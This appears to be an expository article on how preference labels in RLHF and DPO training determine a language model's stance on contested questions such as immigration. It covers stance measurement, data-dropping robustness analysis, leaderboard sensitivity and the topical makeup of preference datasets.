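# How Few Feedback Labels Decide a Language Model's Stance on a Contested Question

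## How feedback labels enter a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece from those probabilities. Developers turn the model into a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude by training it in several stages, some of which use preference labels. A preference label, or feedback label, records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another model judged better.

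Most of these labels have nothing to do with politics or morals. They compare, for example, two explanations of a bug or two summaries of an article. A small share concern contested questions, such as abortion and immigration, on which informed people disagree at least partly because their values differ. A model's stance on such a question is the mix of supporting, opposing and neutral answers it gives over many prompts and many samples. That stance might depend on the few labels about the topic, on all the labels together, or on earlier training. Anyone who wants to know who determined the stance, or how to change it, needs to know which.

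### Before any labels

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of mostly web text. The resulting base model has learned from many arguments about immigration but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy.

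*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder question, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", to illustrate how a model's stance can shift during training. A base model might answer it, or might add three more questions of the same kind. To prompt base models to answer, Bhatia and colleagues had to append "Response:" to each question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to imitate the responses, by minimizing

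$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its example response, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ the set of examples and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. The probability the model gives to the response is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. The loss falls as the example responses become more probable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports an SFT set of 939,104 prompts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI. If some examples discuss immigration, the model learns to imitate their position along with their tone. Bhatia and colleagues find that this stage generally establishes the values a model later expresses.

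### One label about immigration

Preference optimization, meaning any training step that uses preference labels, usually comes next. In the classic version, developers sample two responses to the same prompt from the SFT model and show both to an annotator. Suppose one response to the immigration question gives arguments on each side and declines to choose, the other argues that immigration should continue, and the annotator picks the second.

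An interface may collect more than a choice between two responses. An early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes had room for notes, and annotators graded their preference on an eight-point scale. Developers then reduced the grade to a binary signal for training. Each training example is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the winning response and the losing one. The triple doesn't show whether the annotator agreed with the supportive answer's politics, found it better written or disliked the other answer's hedging. The winning response also isn't necessarily right in any absolute sense, since it only had to beat the one alternative on the screen.

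To learn from such triples, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that a higher score makes a win more likely:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

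This is a strong assumption for contested questions. If 60% of annotators would choose the supportive answer and 40% the neutral one, the best-fitting lead is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. The lead is the same whether annotators split into two camps with firm, opposite views or every annotator is nearly undecided.

### Through a reward model

In the older of two common methods, developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. It is often the SFT model with one extra layer on top. Its loss is

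$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $r_\phi$ for its scores and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of labels. The immigration label pushes the supportive answer's score up relative to the neutral answer's. But the reward model has a single set of parameters for all prompts, so the push can spread. A label about immigration may move scores on asylum policy, and thousands of labels about tone or completeness may move scores on immigration.

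Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own responses score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

In this stage $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts, and the model writes the responses $y$ itself. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

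At this stage, the annotator's triple affects the language model only through the scores, and the prompts need not include any questions about immigration. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training process later models followed, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, OpenAI did not document whether it reused prompts from one stage in another.

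How much $\beta$ matters is clear from the exact solution of this objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the SFT model gives the neutral answer four times as often as the supportive one, and the reward model puts the supportive one ahead by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of the supportive answer grow by a factor of about 2.7, and the neutral answer stays more common, by roughly 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 148, and the supportive answer becomes 37 times as common as the neutral one. Real training runs only approximate this solution. Still, the same labels and the same reward model can leave a model on either side of the line, depending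 on one setting that has nothing to do with immigration. The SFT model matters too, because its probabilities are what the reward multiplies, and an answer it almost never gives needs a very large lead to become common.

### Straight into the language model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt and drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the triples. Write $s(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when the model has become more likely than the reference model to give response $y$. The loss is then

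$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the triples. The quantity $m$ is the margin. It records how much further the model has moved toward the winning response than toward the losing one since DPO began. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training update, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

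The difference in the inner brackets raises the probability of the supportive answer and lowers that of the neutral one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2, and below 0.02 at 4, so a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contributes very little. A pair with a negative margin gets a weight above one half. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

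Here, "ranks correctly" means relative to the reference model. Training starts from that model, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of one half, even if its winner was already far more probable under the SFT model. The weight then shrinks as the model learns from that pair or similar ones. A pair that conflicts with most of the others should keep its weight for longer, which gives a minority of labels some extra influence. It is hard to tell how much from the formula alone, because the bracketed difference also matters. When both responses take the same position on immigration, that difference mostly reflects wording.

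In DPO, $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its reference, without a separate penalty term. To reach a margin of 2, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to grow by 20 when $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 4 when $\beta = 0.5$. With the larger $\beta$, the gradient weights therefore shrink sooner and the model stays closer to its reference.

Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the losing one more than the winning one, and that some researchers think the lost probability goes to responses that don't appear in the data. A label favoring a supportive answer over a neutral one therefore doesn't guarantee more supportive answers, which makes stances harder to predict. The practical effect is not well understood.

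### Who produces the labels

Feedback labels traditionally come from paid annotators, whom developers usually hire through specialized vendors and give detailed written instructions. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that a small contract costs about half a million dollars. Labels also come from users. ChatGPT has shown people two responses and asked which they prefer, and many chat interfaces have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models.

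Increasingly, the labels come from another model, at less than a cent each. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This yielded 340,025 pairs, compared with 118,263 in Anthropic's human-labeled helpfulness set. Developers who keep one pair per prompt get at most about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

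OLMo 2's developers scaled up the same approach. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, they drew responses from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o rate them. They labeled the response with the highest average rating as preferred and a random pick from the others as rejected. The DPO sets cover about 367,000 prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 378,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the immigration question were among them, GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and honesty would determine whether the supportive response ranked above the neutral one.

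Some labels are assigned without comparing the responses. For OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, developers took winning responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and losing ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that a model learns more from the contrast between two responses than from their absolute quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that high contrast was critical to DPO's gains, though it measured those gains on benchmarks and not on stances. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two responses, so one sentence drafted by a person can shape many labels.

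As of November 2026, Lambert describes model-made labels as the norm in popular open datasets for DPO and similar methods. Leading companies still buy human labels and regard them as a competitive advantage, but their mix of human and model-made labels is not public. Training has also gained stages. In several recent recipes, developers put the model through SFT, train specialist copies of it with heavy reinforcement learning, and then merge the specialists' skills into one final model. Much of that reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. No program can check whether a country should stop immigration, so on that question developers still depend on example responses, written principles and preference labels.

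Among tens or hundreds of thousands of labels, how many does one stance depend on? If one label in a thousand touched on immigration, a set the size of OLMo 2's larger one would hold about 380 such labels. Reversing all 380, or even only 20, might change the model's stance on immigration. It might also have little effect, because the other 377,000 labels or the SFT examples had already fixed the stance.

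## What it means for a few labels to decide a stance

To show that 20 labels changed a model's stance on immigration, someone has to measure the stance of a model that trained on those labels and of a model that didn't. Bhatia and colleagues define the stance as an average over questions and answers. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the expected share of answers that take position $s$ (support, neutral or oppose) on a topic is

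$$v_s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p_s(x,y)\big].$$

Here $Q$ is a set of $|Q|$ questions on the topic, $y$ is the model's answer to question $x$, and $p_s(x,y)$ is the probability that $y$ takes position $s$ on the topic. The three shares add up to 1. A model that scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on immigration supports it in about half of its answers, stays neutral in 40% and opposes it in 10%.

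To estimate these numbers, Bhatia and colleagues built V-PRISM, a test set of 550 questions. They started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries, had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, and sorted them by subject. They kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, the death penalty, religion and immigration. The model under test answers every question five times at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words. For each answer, GPT-4o then gives a probability to each of the three positions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92% of them. A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same position as GPT-4o for 93.38% of 25,000 answers.

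The scoring procedure affects what a change in stance can mean. GPT-4o classifies each answer by its position toward the topic, so a "no" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as support for immigration. "Neutral" covers both a careful survey of both sides and an answer that avoids the question. A topic score can also barely change when the answers to a single question change a lot. If a few labels turned every answer to one of the 50 immigration questions from neutral to supportive, the topic's support score would rise by only two points.

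A two-point difference would be hard to detect. Each topic score is based on 250 answers, which gives a 95% margin of error of up to 6 points for one model and up to 9 points for the difference between two models. To reduce the margin on a difference to 2 points in the worst case, a researcher would need about 4,800 answers per model, or 96 to each question, which is feasible. Sampling noise is easier to reduce than other noise because it shrinks with more answers.

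### How much a stance moves when only the question changes

Collecting more answers to the same questions does not remove the effect of wording. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, with three paraphrases of each direct question. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, at least one paraphrase drew the opposite answer. These flips were spread very unevenly across issues, with eight of the nine models flipping on the Kashmir dispute and none on equal rights for women.

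Alali and colleagues also tried four other ways of asking: adding an argument for the opposite side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the framing of the question, and translating it. Across all five methods, the stance held in 118 of the 216 cases. Not all of the changes in the other 98 cases are noise, since an added argument gives the model something new to respond to. Changes under translation are harder to justify because translation adds no new argument, and it had the largest effect. On disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favor the side whose language the prompt used. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 issues and Mistral-7B on 19, so a noise estimate from one model can't be used for another.

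The stance a model expresses also depends on the format of its answer. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, showed models posts by politicians and asked for the model's own position. In 2,000 cases, they asked one model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, five multiple-choice questions with slightly different wording, such as whether it agreed with the post or supported it. In 27% of cases, fewer than four of the five questions gave the same result. In the remaining 1,460, the model also wrote a reply to the post and a comment quoting it. The multiple-choice answers, the reply and the comment all gave the same stance in only 48.9% of these cases. The researchers had set the temperature to 0, so random sampling can't explain the disagreement.

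Some of the conflict between results came from the model that judged the written answers, which was right about 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 quoting comments. But when two annotators reviewed 30 conflicting cases, covering 90 results, they found three wrong labels from the judge and 22 answers that took a position weakly or with qualifications. A mildly supportive answer can easily be labeled either supportive or neutral. A change from support to opposition is therefore better evidence of a real shift than a change into or out of neutral.

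Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, offer a way to separate these kinds of noise. They gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, and sampled 300 configurations of language, instructions, answer format and option order for each model and condition. If $C$ is the model's position on one axis and $s$ is the configuration, then

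$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}(C\mid s)\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid s]\big).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_s[\text{Var}(C\mid s)]$ measures how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The term $\text{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C\mid s])$ measures how much the average answer varies across prompts. Repeating one questionnaire a thousand times shows the variation within that prompt but not the variation across prompts.

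A model's habit of choosing answers by their position can look like a political stance. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks the first option, in the test's standard order, would score 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10. When they balance the order of options and answer keys, the same habit averages exactly at the center, as does random guessing. A score near the center may therefore come from a moderate model or from one that barely responds to the content of the questions.

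A model's stance can also depend on the kind of task. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss voter questionnaire and then asked them to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with parties of the center and center-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak link. Models gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on between 50% (Mistral Large) and 98% (GPT-5.4) of the referendums. Romansh has only about 60,000 regular speakers, so some of the inconsistency may come from the models' poor command of the language.

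Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, crossed 107 Swedish policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings and collected 148,302 responses from six models. They found no clear overall preference in any model, and each model's support depended on the issue and on what the user asked it to write. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two sets of prompts with the same purpose, one made of fill-in templates such as "Write an essay about X" and the other of more natural requests written by a language model. For the same model, topic and user stance, the two sets gave systematically different results, most visibly when the user's stance was neutral.

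On the other side, Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the identity of the model explained over 90% of the variance in political scores and the phrasing less than 2%. That supports comparing, say, Grok with Claude, but it is weaker support for comparing two copies of one model whose training differed by 60 labels, because they are probably much closer to each other than two companies' products are.

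A before-and-after comparison can use the same prompts both times. If a certain wording adds ten points of support to both copies of the model, the ten points cancel. An effect that appears under only one wording does not cancel. If removing some labels changes the multiple-choice answers but not the essays, those labels decided only how the model answers multiple-choice questions. Training also adds noise, because two runs on the same labels in a different order give slightly different models. A deciding set is the smallest set of labels whose removal or reversal changes the measured stance after retraining. A researcher can identify one only if its effect is larger than the variation from wording and training, and holds across several ways of asking.

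### Necessary, sufficient, or a good place to intervene

"These labels decided the stance" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Here $D$ is the full set of preference labels, $S$ is the few in question, and $v(D)$ is the stance of a model trained on $D$, with the base model, the SFT stage and all settings held fixed.

The labels in $S$ are *necessary* if removing them changes the stance, so that $v(D\setminus S)$ differs from $v(D)$. Necessity matters most for responsibility, because it makes little sense to credit or blame the annotators who produced $S$ if the model would have taken the same position without their labels.

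The labels in $S$ are *sufficient* if adding them creates the stance. The test compares $v(B\cup S)$ with $v(B)$, where $B$ is a set that contains no labels on the topic. Labels can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the SFT examples already taught the model to support immigration, and the labels also favor it. Removing the labels then changes little, even though the same labels could have created support in a model whose SFT examples were neutral.

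Suppose thousands of labels reward answers that commit to a position over answers that hedge, and 60 labels about immigration make that position a supportive one. The model might commit to the opposite view without the 60 labels, and it might hedge without the thousands, so the supportive stance depends on both groups. Saying that the 60 labels decided the stance would be true in a sense, but it would leave out most of the explanation.

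A set of labels can also be *a good place to intervene*. Here the developer replaces $S$ with a rewritten version $S'$ and looks at $v((D\setminus S)\cup S')$. Success shows that the developer can change the stance by rewriting these labels, but not where the original stance came from, because strong new labels can override a stance that came from SFT or pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, shifted some stances with specially written pairs that took opposite positions, after ordinary preference data had hardly moved them.

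The definition of a deciding set covers both removing labels, which tests whether they are necessary, and reversing them, which is a simple intervention. Reversing a label usually has a larger effect than removing it, because reversal takes support from one side and adds it to the other. Studies that report only reversals may therefore find smaller deciding sets than studies that report only removals, even for identical models.

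### Finding the smallest set

Statisticians have a precise version of the removal question. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how much of a dataset an economist would have to drop to overturn a study's conclusion. Give each of $N$ data points a weight $w_n$, equal to 1 if the point stays and 0 if it goes. Let $\phi(w)$ be the quantity of interest after repeating the analysis with those weights, and let $W_\alpha$ contain every choice of weights that drops at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The largest change that anyone could cause by dropping that much data is

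$$\Psi_\alpha = \max_{w\in W_\alpha}\big(\phi(w) - \phi(\mathbf{1})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ means that every point stays. The smallest fraction that causes a change larger than $\Delta$ is

$$\alpha^*_\Delta = \inf\{\alpha : \Psi_\alpha > \Delta\}.$$

Broderick and colleagues call $\Psi_\alpha$ the Maximum Influence Perturbation, the points that achieve it the Most Influential Set, and $\alpha^*_\Delta$ the Perturbation-Inducing Proportion. To apply this to a stance, let $\phi$ be the share of opposing answers minus the share of supporting ones, and let $\Delta$ be the current lead of support over opposition. If only removals count, the deciding set has size $\alpha^*_\Delta N$.

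Nobody can compute this directly except in tiny cases. There are more than a billion ways to drop 4 points out of 400, and at one second per analysis it would take over 33 years to try them all. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each point separately, sort the estimates, and drop the points at the top of the list. They then repeat the analysis once without those points. If the conclusion changes, they have proved that the smallest deciding set is no larger than the set they dropped, even if the estimates were poor. If it doesn't change, the deciding set could still be that small, because a different choice of points might have worked. The same reasoning applies to language models, where influence functions supply the estimates and each repetition is a training run.

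Some published results depend on very few data points. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 flipped the sign of the estimated average effect on profit. Other results that Broderick and colleagues checked held after they removed 5% or even 10% of the data. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) found similar cases in biology. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, they looked at which genes are more active in diseased cells than in healthy ones. Dropping less than 1% of the cells could flip the results for thousands of genes, and for hundreds of them, dropping one cell was enough.

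A large dataset doesn't prevent this, and neither does a small standard error, the usual measure of how precise an average is. Suppose a million measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero, enough to count as positive under any ordinary statistical test. But the top 1% of the measurements lie on average about 2.7 above the mean, and removing them lowers the mean by about 0.027, which makes it negative. With a hundred million measurements the standard error would be ten times smaller, and dropping the top 1% would still reverse the sign. Whether dropping a small fraction of the data can reverse the sign depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of individual data points, which Broderick and colleagues describe as a signal-to-noise ratio.

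The ratio seems likely to be low for contested questions, because annotators disagree about them and the average lean may be slight. Small deciding sets are therefore plausible, but only if the model's stance follows the labels on the topic.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 60,000 preference labels, close to the 60,908 in the version of UltraFeedback that Bhatia and colleagues used. Suppose also that 60 of the 60,000 compare a supportive answer about immigration with a neutral one, and that annotators preferred the supportive answer in 33 cases and the neutral answer in 27. As a crude model of training, assume the language model adopts the majority position.

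Removing 7 of the 33 supportive labels, about 0.012% of the data, leaves 26 supportive labels against 27 opposing ones and reverses the majority. Flipping 4 of the 33 instead also reverses it, with 29 against 31.

Now suppose instead that the labels teach the model a general trait, such as committing to a position rather than hedging, and that its support for immigration is one result of that trait. Of the 60,000 labels, 20,000 bear on the trait, and they favor commitment by 11,000 to 9,000, the same 55% majority as before. Reversing that majority takes 2,001 removals (3.3% of the data) or 1,001 flips, so removing all 60 immigration labels would not change the stance.

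| | Stance follows labels on the topic | Stance follows a general trait |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant labels | 60 | 20,000 |
| Split | 33 to 27 | 11,000 to 9,000 |
| Removals that reverse it | 7 | 2,001 |
| Flips that reverse it | 4 | 1,001 |
| Share of all labels removed | 0.012% | 3.3% |

Chance also affects the two possibilities differently. If the developer hired new annotators from a population with the same 55% lean, the majority among 60 fresh labels would go the other way about 18% of the time, so a stance that depends on 60 labels depends partly on which annotators happened to provide them. With 20,000 labels, the majority would practically never change.

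Yet random changes to the dataset would rarely reveal this. Deleting a random 1% of the labels removes, on average, fewer than one of the 60, and has less than a one in ten million chance of reversing their majority. A developer who ran this check many times could wrongly conclude that the stance was stable.

Any 7 of the 33 labels would decide the stance, so there are more than four million different deciding sets of that size. A small deciding set therefore means that the majority was narrow and the group was small, not that seven particular annotators decided the outcome.

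Among other things, the example leaves out how training works. Training adjusts the SFT model's probabilities rather than making the model adopt the majority position. In the Bradley-Terry model, a split of 33 to 27 corresponds to a score lead of about 0.2 for the supportive answer, and a split of 26 to 27 to a lead of about −0.04. Suppose again that the SFT model gives the neutral answer four times as often as the supportive one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of the training objective makes the supportive answer nearly twice as common as the neutral one before the seven removals, and the neutral answer almost six times as common as the supportive one afterward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the neutral answer is more common both before (by about 2.7 to 1) and after (4.3 to 1), so the same removals don't change which answer is more common.

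The 60 labels also don't count equally. In many pairs the two answers differ in style but take nearly the same position, so the value gap (how far the answers differ in stance) is close to zero. Such a pair teaches the model little about immigration, whichever answer won. Labels on other subjects can also affect the model's stance on immigration. The two columns of the table can both apply, since a general trait might supply most of a stance and the topic's own labels the rest. The size of the deciding set could then be almost anything between 7 and 2,001. There might also be no such set among the preference labels, because SFT had already determined the stance.

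### Two votes out of 57,477

The best-known demonstration with real preference data concerns the model rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to compute a Bradley-Terry score for each model and ranks the models by score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method of Broderick and colleagues to 57,477 of these votes. They found that dropping two votes, or 0.00348%, changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. They confirmed this by recomputing the scores without those two votes.

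In both votes, the second-place GPT-4 version lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Given the models' scores, such losses were very unlikely, and an unlikely result changes a score more than a likely one does.

Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The same model stayed on top in 77% of the trials, and in 97% when they removed only 0.1%. A random 1% would contain both of the odd votes only about once in 10,000 trials, so other combinations of votes must account for most of the 23% of trials with a new leader. The two leading models were almost tied, and many small changes could reorder them.

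The difference between worst-case and random removal is clearer on other leaderboards, such as Vision Arena, a similar site for questions about images. Removing 28 well-chosen votes out of 29,845 changed the leader there, but none of 100 random removals of 1% of the votes did. Huang and colleagues also tried counting models as tied for first if their confidence intervals overlapped, but removing 29 votes still changed the set of leaders on Chatbot Arena. The intervals estimate how much a score would vary with a new random sample of votes, not how much it depends on the most influential votes in the current sample.

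The most robust leaderboard was MT-bench with human judges, where changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and 80 carefully written questions may explain this. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the top two may be further apart.

There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 0.00348% to language models, even though reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula. First place in a ranking depends on the sign of the difference between two scores, so if the difference is tiny, a tiny change is enough to reverse it. A stance is a set of shares, which can shift by a point or two without any reversal. Leaderboard scores also come only from the votes, whereas a language model starts preference optimization with tendencies from pretraining and SFT, and $\beta$ keeps it near them. Finally, each vote on Chatbot Arena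 directly affects the scores of two models, while a preference label affects a stance through millions or billions of parameters that other labels are changing at the same time.

A network may still be no harder to sway than a leaderboard. A large network can memorize individual examples, which a list of scores can't do, and a rare label with few others to contradict it might have a lasting effect. The leaderboard result shows that a very small share of preference data can decide an outcome when the margin is thin, but it doesn't show how often stances have margins that thin.

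For the same reason, a count of labels means little unless the margin is reported with it. If a model gives 51 supportive answers and 49 opposing ones, a handful of labels might reverse the majority by changing only two answers in a hundred, and few users would notice. If the same handful moved the split from 80–20 to 20–80, the labels would have decided the stance in a much stronger sense.

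## What preference datasets contain on contested questions

A few labels can decide a model's stance on immigration only if some labels concern immigration and the two responses in those pairs take different positions. There are few published figures on either point. Developers seldom report how many of their labels concern a given topic, and most outside audits sort the data by broad values or by style.

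### Counting labels by topic

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a topic count, based on a search of the training data of Olmo 3 and two other open models. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and most of the neutral ones had nothing to do with politics. In Olmo 3's DPO data, 1.88% of 223,736 documents leaned left and 0.42% leaned right. In its SFT data, the shares were 2.27% and 0.36%. Pretraining datasets had about twice the share of political content, 5.4% on average, but leaned left less strongly, with roughly two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 4.5 in the DPO data and 6.3 in the SFT data.

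These shares are rough estimates. On news articles that people had already labeled, the two models together identified only 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and they misclassified 14% of the neutral articles as partisan.

GPT-5.4 mini then classified whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. The counts appear to be for the post-training data of OLMo 2, whose DPO set had 313,609 documents.

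| Policy | DPO documents for | DPO documents against | Share of DPO set | SFT documents for | SFT documents against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,796 | 221 | 0.96% | 1,466 | 43 |
| Environmental protection | 1,312 | 73 | 0.44% | 304 | 9 |
| Free-market economics | 195 | 668 | 0.28% | 44 | 108 |
| Law and order | 311 | 485 | 0.25% | 51 | 115 |
| Larger welfare state | 583 | 71 | 0.21% | 181 | 15 |
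| Open foreign policy | 373 | 96 | 0.15% | 72 | 12 |
| Budget restraint | 50 | 398 | 0.14% | 17 | 56 |
| Limits on migration | 76 | 160 | 0.08% | 17 | 87 |

Migration has the fewest DPO documents, at 236. If the counts belong to Olmo 3's smaller set instead, migration's share is 0.11%. A preference dataset of 60,000 labels with a similar share would have between 45 and 63 labels that take a side on migration, so very small groups of on-topic labels seem realistic. Abortion does not have its own row.

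The counts don't show which side the labels favored, because Ceron and colleagues report one stance per document and policy without comparing the preferred response with the rejected one. Some of the 160 documents that oppose limits on migration may be pairs in which both responses oppose them, leaving almost no value gap. The table also leaves out documents that discuss migration without taking a side.

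In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) measured how often seven values appear in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 169,000 human-labeled comparisons. Five researchers read 6,501 texts from it and assigned each to one of the values. Information seeking (2,403 texts) and knowledge (1,999) made up about two thirds of the sample, while "justice and rights" was the smallest category, with 203 texts, or 3.1%. Using a classifier trained on these labels, the team estimated that category's share of the whole dataset at 1.76%, which would be about 3,000 comparisons.

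Perhaps only a few of those 3,000 concern a contested question. Obi and colleagues' examples of justice and rights include a user who asks how to buy a slave, while a question about abortion law could easily be classified under knowledge instead. *Value Imprint* gives no share for abortion, immigration or any other single topic.

### Whether the two responses disagree

Obi and colleagues found almost the same mix of values among preferred and rejected texts. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of each, and knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones. This is weak evidence that the labels don't favor any values over others, because the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each text, and the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share the same conversation up to the final reply. In longer conversations, the classifier would therefore have processed the same opening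 twice. Even with full texts, large differences within pairs could cancel out in the totals.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the two responses in each pair. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the differences with 32 features per dataset. A language model then described each feature in words. With these features, they could separate the differences that annotators had a chance to judge from those that predicted which response won.

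One of their seven datasets was PRISM, which supplied the V-PRISM questions and records how people ranked responses from 21 models. PRISM's creators encouraged participants to raise controversial subjects, so it should contain far more contested questions than an ordinary dataset. Even so, the abortion feature applies to only 4% of its pairs, and it captures whether a response gives substantive information about abortion. At equal length, responses that do so win 11 percentage points more often.

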